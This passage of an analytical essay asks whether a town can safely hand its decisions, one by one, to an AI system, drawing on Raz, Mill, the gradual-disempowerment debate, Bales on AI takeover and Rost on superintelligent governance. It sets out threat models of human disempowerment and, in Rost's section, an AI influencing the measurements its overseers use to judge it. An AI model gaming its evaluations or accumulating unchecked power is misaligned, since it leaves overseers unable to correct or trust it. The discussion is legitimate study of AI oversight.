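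Giving every resident an AI agent that votes as she would might not avoid the loss. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider proposals of this sort, including an attempt to predict individuals' political preferences from survey data on Brazil's 2022 election. They think existing systems cannot do this reliably. On their view, reliable agents might well represent people more faithfully than politicians do, but nobody acquires civic virtue by sending an agent, and people would lose the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with opponents. Lazar and Manuali also find it hard to see why the losing side should accept the result.

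Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a people has no will independent of the procedures through which it forms and expresses one. They would therefore let AI summaries of public opinion guide decisions but not bind anyone. If they are right, the puzzle's assumption that the AI is the better judge is doubtful for a whole class of decisions. A bridge is corroded whether or not the council discusses it, but there may be no fact about what the town wants from its youth clubs until the town has argued about it. An AI system cannot be the better judge of a fact that does not yet exist. It could still be the better judge of what the town ought to want, so the argument exempts fewer decisions from the puzzle than it first seems to.

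### What a visit to the doctor costs

In the example of the boundary with no exact place, a council that had deferred 62 times weighed a gain of 1 against no loss and deferred a 63rd time. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, gives a reason to think there is always a loss. Wolff holds that people have a duty to take responsibility for what they do, which means working out what they ought to do and making the final decision themselves. An autonomous person may do what someone else tells him, but not because he has been told. He learns from others as one mathematician learns from another, by following the argument, rather than taking their word as people take an explorer's word about places they cannot see.

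By this standard every deferral forfeits some autonomy. Wolff says he forfeits some when he sees his doctor, because he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, though he does not also defer to the doctor on legal matters. He concedes that this is obviously reasonable, and even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to give up one's autonomy.

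Conceding that people can reasonably forfeit some autonomy weakens the duty to be autonomous, but makes it more useful here. If people can forfeit some of their autonomy, then autonomy comes in degrees, and Wolff does speak of an obligation to achieve the highest degree of it possible. Someone who defers to a doctor then gives up much less autonomy than someone who abdicates.

But a loss of autonomy at every step will not by itself stop the council from deferring. Suppose each deferral brings a gain of 1, as before, and a loss of 0.5 in autonomy. Every deferral is still worth making, so the council makes all 100, gaining 100 and losing 50. If it also loses 200 because the town has stopped governing itself, the net loss is 150. If each deferral meant a loss of more than 1, the council would not make even the first, and a patient who reasoned in the same way would never go to the doctor. Wolff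 can show that every deferral involves some loss of autonomy, but to show that deferrals are worse together than they are individually, he would need that loss to grow as they accumulate, and nothing in his account of the doctor implies that it does.

Wolff's idea of autonomy also does not fit a town well. On a sinking ship, he says, he might follow the captain's orders only because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. He would then be making his own decision, not obeying. A council could reason the same way about every ruling the system makes. It might adopt the bus timetable because drivers and passengers already rely on it, and the parking charges because the shops have planned around them. Its members would be fully autonomous in Wolff's sense, even though the system had determined everything that happened in the town.

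Owens instead thinks that obeying a command threatens liberty because it transfers responsibility. A soldier who confiscates a car on an officer's orders can refer the angry motorist to the officer. A patient who takes her doctor's advice cannot pass on responsibility, so on his account she does not lose this kind of liberty. If the AI system only advises, the council likewise remains answerable for all 100 kinds of decision, despite having settled none of them. If the system commands, responsibility passes to something that people can criticize but, as Sparks and Jayaram noted, cannot blame. Residents with a complaint would then have nobody to take it to, and some liberty would be lost from the first command.

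### The reply that self-government is one more reason

Raz's answer is that if people have reason to rule themselves, that reason is among those that already apply to them, and it counts in the test like any other. If a town would lose too much self-government by following the AI system, then following it does not help the town conform better to its reasons as a whole. The normal justification condition then fails, and the system has no authority. Hershovitz reports that Raz accepted that participation is valuable in itself and may justify tolerating "some shortfall" in how well a government performs.

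Hershovitz anticipated this reply and objected that it makes the condition empty. If every value that bears on legitimacy counts as a reason in the test, the test can accommodate whichever theory of legitimacy turns out to be true, so it no longer competes with any of them. He also gives two arguments that Raz did not intend this interpretation. First, Raz treated the choice of a career as an exception to the normal justification condition. On the absorbing interpretation, he could have said instead that nobody ever does better by letting a government choose their career. Second, the test concerns only reasons that bear on the subject of the directive. A directive about prescription drugs passes if it leads people to better decisions about drugs, and whether it leads them to make those decisions in the right way is irrelevant to the test.

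The charge of emptiness is partly right. Suppose someone holds that the best diet is whatever keeps a person healthiest. She can accept every discovery about vitamins without changing her view, but that view does not explain why any vitamin is good for people. Similarly, a follower of Raz can accept that a town has reason to govern itself, but must learn from Mill, Pettit or Hershovitz what that reason is and how much it weighs. The service conception still has content elsewhere. Pre-emption, for instance, is a substantial claim about what people should do with their reasons once an authority has spoken, and many philosophers reject it.

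Pre-emption is a bigger problem for the reply than emptiness is. If the town's reason to govern itself is a reason like any other, the AI system should weigh it along with punctuality and cost when it decides who is to run the buses. Its ruling would then settle how much self-government the town should have, and a councillor who protested that the town ought to run its own buses would be counting that reason twice, like the driver in a hurry. A follower of Raz can avoid this by keeping the question outside the system's jurisdiction. That seems right, but it makes the reason unlike the others, because the town keeps it for itself however well the system could weigh it. Supporters of the third view have been saying much the same.

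A further difficulty is that Raz's test applies to one subject at a time, while self-government is a reason the residents have together. Suppose the town has 20,000 residents, and each would do better on roads, housing and everything else by following the system. Whether any one of them follows it makes no difference to whether the town governs itself, so each could give self-government enormous weight and still find that it did not count against her own deference. The council can act on this reason because it acts for all the residents, but if they started following the system directly, nobody would have to apply the test on the town's behalf.

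The claim that the service conception cannot count self-government is therefore too strong. A council can count it, provided that someone else has set its value and the system does not do the weighing. If they used the same weights, a follower of Raz and a supporter of the third view would usually tell the council to stop deferring at the same point, though for different reasons. Neither could tell a council that had already deferred 62 times whether to refuse the 63rd deferral.

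## The view that accumulated deferral undermines its own justification

The dispute so far has been about whether a town that stops deciding for itself loses anything, assuming all its decisions are good. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the decisions would stay good. They argue that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's labour, consent and participation to run. As AI takes over what people used to do, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

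If that is right, the council's early deferrals were justified only because the AI system and its vendor were still accountable to the town. After all 100 deferrals, very little keeps them accountable.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Position*, the conference version of the paper, distinguishes people's explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions need their cooperation, which nobody designed. An army needs soldiers who will fight and a tax office needs clerks who will come to work, so those in charge cannot treat them too badly.

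David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years mainly because freedom and private property were best for economic growth. That would change if machines did nearly all the work. Even a society that loved people would push them out of important jobs, because putting a human surgeon in charge would look reckless once machines operated more safely. Investors would then see little point in paying for anyone's education. The trouble may start before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which distinguishes deference from disempowerment, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI, whose output might be more efficient but increasingly out of line with human values.

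A government that taxes AI companies has less need for a prosperous workforce, and one with automated police need not worry that officers will refuse an order. Oil states are a partial precedent, since rulers who live off oil revenue can give their people less say. Duvenaud adds that a government might also want to shut citizens out, because people who depended on state payments might spend their free time campaigning for larger ones, and the government might find this constant pressure hard to tolerate.

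Culture used to face a similar constraint. A group whose customs stopped it from feeding or defending itself tended to shrink or disappear. If machines do the work and also produce most of what people read and watch, ideas that are bad for people can spread without weakening the economy.

The three changes reinforce each other. People without wages have less money for newspapers and political campaigns, so the government hears less from them and has less reason to protect their incomes. Both developments look sensible in a culture that treats human judgment as a safety risk.

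The same thing can happen within one town. When the council first defers on bus timetables, its transport planner still reads them, the drivers refuse unsafe shifts, and the vendor worries about losing the contract. Then the council defers on staffing, and the planner's job is cut. It defers on vehicles, and driverless buses replace the drivers. It defers on purchasing, and the system chooses the town's suppliers, including its own vendor. Each later deferral, though not about timetables, removes somebody who would have noticed a bad timetable or objected to it.

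### A comparison that moves

Suppose people judge correctly 80% of the time and the AI system 90%. They defer, and the normal justification condition holds by a margin of ten points. Years later, people are out of practice and judge correctly only 60% of the time. The system's accuracy has also fallen, to 70%, because nobody checks it. The system is still ten points more accurate than people, so the condition still holds, although the results are worse than before anyone deferred.

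The condition does not account for the decline because it compares following the authority with what the subject would now do without it. Similarly, a supermarket that has driven every baker out of town can remain the best place to buy bread even if its own bread gets worse.

This could happen gradually across the council's 100 kinds of decision. Suppose that after n deferrals, the accuracy of both the council and the system has fallen by n²/500 percentage points in every field. Accuracy falls slowly at first, while plenty of people are still checking, and then faster.

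| Deferrals made | Council's accuracy | System's accuracy | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 78.75% | 88.75% | 81.25% |
| 50 | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| 75 | 68.75% | 78.75% | 76.25% |
| 100 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The early deferrals help the town, which does best after 25. At 50 it is back where it started, and after that it does worse than if it had never deferred. Yet the system leads by ten points in every row, so a council that compares the two field by field never finds a reason to stop deferring.

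The best stopping point is the same as in the earlier example of harms that grow with each deferral, but the harm here consists entirely of bad decisions instead of the town's loss of self-government.

A council using the running test would stop at 25, provided it counted each new deferral's effects on all the other fields. Raz's condition gives it little reason to do so. If Hershovitz is right that the test concerns only reasons that bear on the subject of a directive, then the harm that a deferral on parking does to the buses does not count against the system's authority over parking.

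This also complicates the claim that premise 1 of the puzzle, on which every deferral passes both conditions, becomes false. If the system fell to 55% while the council was at 60%, it would fail the normal justification condition and, under Raz's theory, lose its authority. But in the table the system never falls below the council, so premise 1 stays true as far as this condition is concerned. A supporter of the causal argument therefore has to say that the condition itself makes the wrong comparison.

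### Comparing with a history that did not happen

An obvious repair is to compare the system with what people would now achieve if they had never deferred. The system's 70% is then lower than their 80%, which reveals the harm.

Nobody can observe how the council would have performed had it not deferred. Perhaps it would have stayed at 80%. Or perhaps the town's problems have become so much harder that a council that had not deferred would now manage only 55%, in which case deferring has raised the figure by 15 points. The council would observe the same 60% and 70% either way. It could ask the AI system to estimate what would have happened, but the reliability of an unchecked system is itself in doubt.

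The assessment also depends on which alternative the system is compared with. The council could have deferred on nothing, on everything, or on only the 25 kinds of decision where deferring would have served the town best. A system that does better than no deferral may still do worse than limited deferral.

Even a reliable answer would not settle what the council should do today. If the council learned that deferring had been a mistake, it would still have to choose between its own 60% accuracy and the system's 70%, and rejecting the system out of regret would lead to more bad decisions. The historical comparison is more useful for judging how the town got here, or for warning a town that has not started deferring.

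### How fast the ability to object might fade

How much this matters depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge and challenge what AI systems do. Sahoo (2026) tries to model this decline in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, hidden dangers. Sahoo expects this tendency to get worse when AI systems control what people pay attention to, because emergencies attract more attention.

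For example, an institution spends its money on a burst water main and moves the engineer who studies flood risk to emergency repairs. After enough years of this, it has few people left who can question the AI's recommendations, so it delegates more. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people gave them at the start, even after people's views have changed, because nobody is in a position to revise those values.

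In Sahoo's basic equation, an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks each year by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions it has delegated, and by another 9% if the capacity goes unused. An institution that delegated everything would lose half its capacity in less than four years if it stopped practising, and in more than eight if it kept practising. In the simulations, institutions reach a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with standard safeguards such as a register of challenges to AI decisions.

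Those dates deserve little weight. Capacity can never rise in the basic equation, so Sahoo has assumed much of the decline that the model is meant to demonstrate. The support for the rates is also uneven. One source for the 9% is a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is a poor source for a claim about institutional forgetting.

Sahoo's "legitimacy paradox" is more useful here and does not depend on the model. A decision by a system that pursues a stated objective can look more legitimate than the same decision by an official with moods and opinions. It looks most legitimate in fields too complicated for anyone to check the system. But on Placani's reading of Raz, an authority is legitimate only if its subjects can form a reliable belief that it is. The system would therefore lack legitimate authority in the fields where people are most inclined to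 accept it.

### What humanity could lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things disempowerment might mean. Domination is AI systems having illegitimate power over people, and Bales concentrates on cases where they use it. Incapacitation is people losing the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over how civilisation develops.

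Having power over someone does not necessarily disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, tells players when to train and where to play, but the players agree to this and benefit from it.

Bales asks what each kind of disempowerment would require if AI systems seized power, and finds the requirements demanding. Domination is most likely if the systems are strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Domination would also require force to serve the systems better than trade. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement become much more likely if some systems have goals with no natural limit, such as always making more money, rather than limited ones, such as advising on a single trade in the next minute. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of these claims speculative.

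The gradual argument does not depend on most of these requirements, because people hand over their influence voluntarily. Bales sets that route aside but acknowledges in the notes that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, as locusts strip a field.

In Bales's terms, the council's 100 deferrals disenfranchise the town. The other views disagree about whether that is bad in itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to fear disenfranchisement that doesn't depend on the value of deciding for oneself: it may lead to incapacitation. This matters even to someone who has never cared who sets the bus timetable, because they still need to get to hospital.

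People can lose their say without losing the other things they care about, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a future in which people are numerous and well off but have permanently lost any meaningful say, even if they keep formal authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Much of the criticism of the gradual argument is about whether losing the say would mean losing these other things.

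### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, in the 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that justified deferrals to AI would not lead all humans to lose self-government. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument that they would either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want, or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People with money will still decide which films and books succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies will have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned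 AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity will be disempowered, but a poor defence of the council. Suppose 12 shareholders own the town's AI system and keep it firmly under control. The transport planner and the drivers are still gone, and the shareholders have little reason to care whether the buses reach the hospital. An authority has to help the particular people subject to it, so if it stops helping the residents, it makes no difference to them that 12 people elsewhere are still in charge.

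### Whether an aligned AI would give warning

A harder objection is that AI systems that really acted in people's interests would tell them to stop deferring. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put this to Duvenaud, who called it the biggest reason for hope.

It is especially strong against the puzzle, which assumes that the system is the better judge of each matter. If the system is also the better judge of how much the council should hand over, the council can avoid handing over too much by asking it. In the table's example, an honest system would recommend stopping after 25 deferrals. It could also decline the 26th, or hand back some decisions if the council had already gone too far. So the causal argument works only if the council doesn't ask, the system answers badly, or the council can't act on the answer.

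People might well not ask. To make the best case he can for the argument he criticises, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies competing to please their customers. In his scenario, most people come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term danger, and they treat warnings from everyone else as an attack on their status.

The answer might also be bad. In the table, the system's accuracy falls as the deferrals accumulate, so its advice about when to stop deferring is least reliable when the town most needs it. A vendor paid for each additional deferral would have little interest in improving that advice.

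Duvenaud replies that people may be unable to act on good advice. Everyone may see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as can happen before a world war. If a company that keeps people in charge grows 2% a year more slowly than its automated rival, it will be about half the rival's size after 35 years, even if both companies heard the same warning. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal AI, since it would help them organise against the government. Officials might keep the loyal version and give everyone else a restricted one.

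Davidson thinks coordination would be easier than this, because only a few states and companies matter, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them reach agreements. Such agreements might well protect the parties to them, but it is less certain that those parties would bargain for anyone else. Duvenaud does not claim to know whether better advice or fiercer competition would prevail in the long run.

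Davidson also suggests leaving the problem until it appears, because a gradual loss gives people time to understand it and they will by then have powerful AI to help. But a council that waits has to be able to recognise the problem. In the table, its overall results are slightly better for a period and then, after 50 deferrals, exactly as good as at the start. The council would have no obvious cause for alarm, even if none of the harms were delayed.

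### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows or reverses the decline. People in these scenarios see their influence shrinking and do very little, whereas historically people have often fought back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects similar movements to grow, setting people whose livelihoods depend on AI against people it has displaced.

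The history of the English monarchy partly supports him. Kings kept many of their formal powers after losing real power, which fits the idea that authority can become hollow. But they lost that power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and his son James II fled the country.

Resistance is therefore likely, but the causal argument also gives a reason to think it would weaken. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because studios needed writers, and a strike by people whose work nobody needed would not have that effect. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to hold off a revolution. If that is right, people will have the most power to resist early on, when few of them see a need to.

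Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Divergence would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. It would also give some evidence about the history that nobody can observe, because people could compare a country that deferred on a quarter of its public decisions with a neighbour that deferred on nearly all of them. The comparison would be rough, because the countries would differ in other ways and the more cautious one might lose its best engineers to the other.

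### If the decisions stayed good

Davidson also objects to treating the handover of decisions as bad in itself. He thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A supporter of the causal argument can accept this if the AI stays well aligned. Suppose the town's system stayed right 90% of the time for years with nobody checking it. Republicans and democratic critics could still object to the residents' position, but someone who relied only on the causal argument would have to admit that the deferrals had turned out well.

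Such a person could object only to the risk, and the risk might be worth taking. If the system had a 95% chance of staying at 90% accuracy and a 5% chance of falling to 40%, its expected accuracy would be 87.5%, which is above the council's original 80%. The risk looks much worse if the town could never recover from such a fall.

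## Whether being able to take decisions back is enough

A town whose decisions have got worse is in much less trouble if it can go back to making them itself. The council in the example might even say that it never stopped governing, because it chose to rely on the AI system and could choose otherwise tomorrow. Raz makes a similar claim about authority in general in his 2006 article. He writes that people who follow an authority keep their "ultimate self-reliance", since they rely on their own judgment in recognising that authority, just as they do in keeping a promise or using a technical device.

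Being able to take decisions back helps the council only if it can judge whether the system still deserves to be obeyed, and can run the town itself if the system does not.

### What self-reliance requires

Kirby (2017) argues in *The Service Conception* that Raz's claim holds only if an authority has no legitimacy for people who do not reliably believe in it. Suppose the AI system could bind a resident who had studied its record and wrongly concluded that it was no good. She would judge that she should ignore the system, so she would not be relying on herself if she obeyed it.

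Kirby divides this requirement into two parts. The resident must believe that the system meets Raz's conditions, at least in the sense that she would agree if asked. She must also be able to confirm that belief by an inquiry as thorough as the matter deserves.

Raz seems to accept the requirement in 2006, but Kirby finds him rejecting it in a 1998 article, which defends the authority of governments that act on sound principles, even over citizens who dispute those principles. Raz describes Nazis and religious extremists as "the people we need a government to control", and they are unlikely to conclude after an inquiry that the government is legitimate. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether a government's authority over people depends on their believing it is legitimate. If it does, the government can restrain such people but cannot punish them for breaking its laws, because those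 laws never bound them. If it does not, the laws bind them, but they are no longer following their own judgment.

A council that appeals to its self-reliance has to choose the first option, and so has to keep its belief in the system reliable. A principle Raz stated in 1979 suggests how much this involves. He wrote that reason "never justifies abandoning one's autonomy", meaning a person's right and duty to act on her own judgment of what she ought to do, all things considered. Kirby notes that Raz neither argued for this principle nor explicitly repeated it. If it is correct, people can hand over any decision except the decision about whom to follow. A council would hand over that decision too if it asked the AI system whether to go on trusting it and treated the answer as final.

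### One decision in place of a hundred

Suppose the council keeps that one decision and hands over all the others. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered a more extreme case, a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought that society should normally respect people's voluntary choices in order to protect their liberty. But this man gives up all future use of his liberty, so respecting his choice would defeat that purpose. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require someone to be "free not to be free". The man used his own judgment to choose his master, but he would not still be relying on himself a year later.

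Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom, but he did not say what happens when these limits add up. A man could sell his week in 168 contracts of one hour each. Any one of them would resemble a small part-time job, but all 168 would leave him without a free hour. He would be a slave if the contracts ran for life, but would only have a terrible job if he could end any of them at a month's notice. Mill himself thought that people should have some freedom to withdraw from perhaps every contract except those about money.

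So it makes a large difference that the council can change its mind, but its one remaining decision determines much less than the decisions it replaced. An annual vote on whether to keep the system has two possible results, while a council that answered one yes-or-no question in each of its 100 fields could produce 2¹⁰⁰. Councillors who vote to keep the system express confidence in it, but they don't say whether the town should spend more on youth clubs or on bridges. A train passenger leaves the driving to someone else but still chooses where to go, whereas the council has also let the system choose the town's priorities.

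A standing decision to defer also has to cover cases nobody foresaw, including those where, as Quigley argued, a non-expert can see that an authority is mistaken. In another of Quigley's examples, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the main US public health agency advised that masks were useful only for medical providers and people who knew or strongly suspected they were infected. A shopper with no training in epidemiology could wonder why a mask would help a nurse but not her.

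According to Quigley, people therefore cannot specify in advance where they should defer. They have to think about each case to find out whether it is an exception, but pre-emption is supposed to make that thinking unnecessary. Quigley's proposed habit of obedience depends on someone being able to notice when something looks wrong, which for the council means having staff who still read the timetables.

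### Taking back any function or all of them

Suppose that each of the council's 100 functions takes ten trained staff to run, and that the council has handed over all 100 but kept 200 staff who can work on any of them. It could take back the buses, parking, planning, bridges or any other single function. But it has enough staff to run only 20 functions at a time, even though it could choose those 20 in more than 500 billion billion ways.

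Being able to take back each decision is therefore different from being able to take back all of them at once. Similarly, a bank can let any one depositor withdraw her savings today, but it would have to close if all of them came at once. Banks can usually manage because few depositors want their money on the same day. A town that relies on one AI system for everything has no such protection, because a single fault could spoil all the system's decisions. The council would then need to take back all 100 functions at the same time, and it would have nobody to run 80 of them.

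The council could get into this position even if each deferral it made was reversible at the time. Suppose it begins with 1,000 staff, ten for each function. Whenever it hands over a function, it dismisses eight of the ten and keeps the other two in a general reserve.

| Functions handed over | Functions still run by the council | Functions the reserve could take back | Most the council could run at once |
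|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 75 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 98 | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

From the fifth deferral onwards, the reserve is large enough for the council to take back the function it has just handed over, so a council that used the separate test would find each of these deferrals reversible. The last column shows what it would miss. In an earlier example, a town stops governing itself once its council has deferred on 80 of its 100 kinds of decision, so the council needs at least 21. If functions that it could take back count towards the 21, the town abdicates at the 99th deferral.

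These numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if anyone in the reserve can do any job. If the 200 were specialists, with two for each function, the council could not fully staff any function. Training the other 800 at 50 a year would take 16 years, and by then many of the people who could teach them would have retired.

Taking back one function may also be easy only because the AI system is still running the rest. A council that went back to planning its own bus timetable would get passenger numbers from the ticketing system, drivers' hours from payroll and the roadworks schedule from the highways department. If the AI system ran all three, the council would still depend on it for that information. It would lose that help if it tried to take back everything.

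The power to take back decisions is worth having even when it covers only 20 functions. The council could use it to resume the 20 that mattered most, and the threat of losing them might deter the vendor from acting dishonestly. On the republican view, it would also reduce domination in those 20 areas.

### Whether weighing advice keeps judgment alive

A council might try to avoid all this by never deferring, treating everything the AI system produced as advice and thinking every matter through for itself. Lange recommends something close to this, with the system's output as one reason among others, and expects it to keep experts in practice because they have to watch for anything the system has missed. The need for someone to catch mistakes is also an argument for human control that does not depend on moral or political values.

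Suppose a councillor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, an AI system does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 410. The system will be right on about 380 of those and the councillor on about 30, so the system is right about 93% of the time when they disagree. When they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. A councillor who weighs the advice correctly should therefore be more confident when she agrees with the system, but she should not overrule it unless she knows something special about the question. Without such knowledge, she will give the same answers as if she had deferred.

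This result does not depend much on the mistakes being unrelated. In the best case for the councillor, she is right on every question the system gets wrong. They would disagree on 450 questions, and the system would still be right on 400 of them, or 89%.

The councillor should overrule the system only where she is the better judge, as the council was on listed buildings. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions are about her own street, and she gets 99% of those right. She will disagree with the system on about one of the 20, and should then trust her own judgment. Lange's exceptions allow for this, but all her weighing has changed only about one decision in 1,000.

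She is unlikely to keep it up for long. To weigh the advice properly, she has to form her own opinion on all 1,000 questions, preferably before seeing the system's answers. Like the subjects of Mill's good despot, she would have little reason to make the effort, since her opinions would change almost nothing.

A group could contribute more than one councillor. If about 65 residents were each right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 95% of the time, as often as the system. When the majority and the system disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right, so the residents' vote would deserve as much weight as the system's answer. But people in the same town read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. If they also read the system's advice before voting, they would be more likely to share its errors.

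The councillor's opinions may be more useful for checking the system than for improving its answers. If the system deteriorated until it was right only half the time, she would disagree with it on about 500 questions in 1,000 instead of 410, and would notice if she kept count. Over only 100 questions, a rise from 41 disagreements to 50 might be chance. A councillor who was right 80% of the time would see disagreements rise from 23 to 50 in 100, which would be hard to miss.

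This check stops working if her own judgment gets bad enough. Someone who is right only half the time will disagree with the system on about half the questions, however good or bad it is. So weighing advice can preserve judgment, but mostly in people who were good judges to start with and who keep doing work that rarely changes anything. Even they could only tell that the system had failed, and replacing it would still take the other 800 staff.

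### When nobody can follow the system's reasoning

The councillor could at least understand the questions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what happens when no one can understand an AI system's reasoning. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed, without needing to say so, that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly comparable.

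Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has authority over one defined area, while existing governments keep everything else. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Governments can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it at regular intervals, so formally people could take back everything they had given it.

The arrangement still fails four of Rost's six requirements, no matter how people build it. One of the four is that people can effectively contest what the system does. Rost argues that a formal right to override the system is not enough if people cannot use that right in practice.

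Central banks publish their reasoning, answer questions from legislators and can lose their leaders if they perform badly. These checks are largely independent. A legislature that finds a bank's reasoning obscure can still question its governor or appoint a new one, because legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether inflation is on target. But if overseers could not assess an AI system's performance at all, every check on it would fail for the same reason. Three checks that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail for the same reason.

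Rost sees Raz's theory as the most promising route to legitimate authority for AI, because people can assess a system's record without following its reasoning. But a sufficiently capable system could anticipate how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measurements captured what people cared about. Kirby's requirement would then not be met, because nobody's belief in the system would be reliable.

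Legislatures would also be under pressure to loosen the limits on the system's authority. If it succeeded in one area, they would have good reason to give it another, and each handover would have democratic authorisation. Rost thinks this would erode existing governments' authority as surely as a seizure of power would. Regular renewal votes would not be much of a safeguard by then, because a government with enough staff to run only 20 of its 100 functions could hardly vote no.

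The ancient Romans did manage to take back power they had delegated. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned immediately. Rost points out that Cincinnatus was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. An AI system that far surpassed its overseers might not face such pressure.

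Rost's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that people could not understand the system's reasoning even with full access to it. If the reasoning were merely hidden, better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve much of the problem. People can also easily judge much of a town's business by its results. Passengers know whether the bus came, even if they can't understand how the timetable was made. It is harder to tell whether a flood defence is adequate or a child protection policy is working, so the argument is more worrying in those cases.

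Rost also considers the objection that criteria drawn from democratic theory were bound to rule out an incomprehensible ruler, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. This shows that the criteria can be met, but every institution that does well on them has overseers who can understand what it does.

### Promises to keep people in control

Governments and AI companies have both promised to preserve human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will use its G20 presidency next year to seek agreement on four "guardrails". The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on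 developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

The first guardrail protects decisions one at a time. A town could hand all 100 of its functions to AI systems that did what it wanted, watch each system closely and have an off switch for every one. The town would satisfy the guardrail, but if it switched all the systems off, it could replace only 20 of them. None of the other three guardrails limits how much people hand over. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future. That comes closer to protecting people's control over decisions as a whole, but a government could shape AI's future and still leave most other matters to AI.

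Intervening in even a single AI system may be difficult. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which advises the government on AI risks, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

Anthropic's promise takes the form of instructions to its AI model, Claude. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that it requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. This rule does concern the total power handed over, because handing over a single decision, such as a bus timetable, could not disempower humanity. But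 it restricts what Claude does, and in the council's case the councillors give the power away. If Claude considered each request separately, it could draw up all 100 sets of rulings without finding one that broke the rule. To apply the rule to the total, it would need to know how much the town had already handed over, including to other companies' systems.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the constitution also tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's request. That rule might stop a mayor from using the system to seize control of the town, but it would probably not have stopped the council from handing over its functions in 100 lawful votes.

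These instructions also do not cover every model. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Even if Claude refused to take on a town's 99th function, the council could ask a competitor's system to do it.

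## Whether deferrals to AI are accumulating

Promises to keep people in control matter most if people are already giving control away. Four changes would show that deferrals were accumulating: a person or public body would hand over more kinds of decisions, check each one less, rarely take any back, and pass them all to the same few AI systems.

Figures on how much people use AI don't measure any of these changes. A council that asked an AI system 1,000 questions about buses last year and 10,000 this year has still handed over at most one kind of decision. Use can also fall as deferral grows. If the council told its staff to adopt every timetable the system produced, the councillors would no longer need to ask it about buses.

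### Consequential work in ordinary chats

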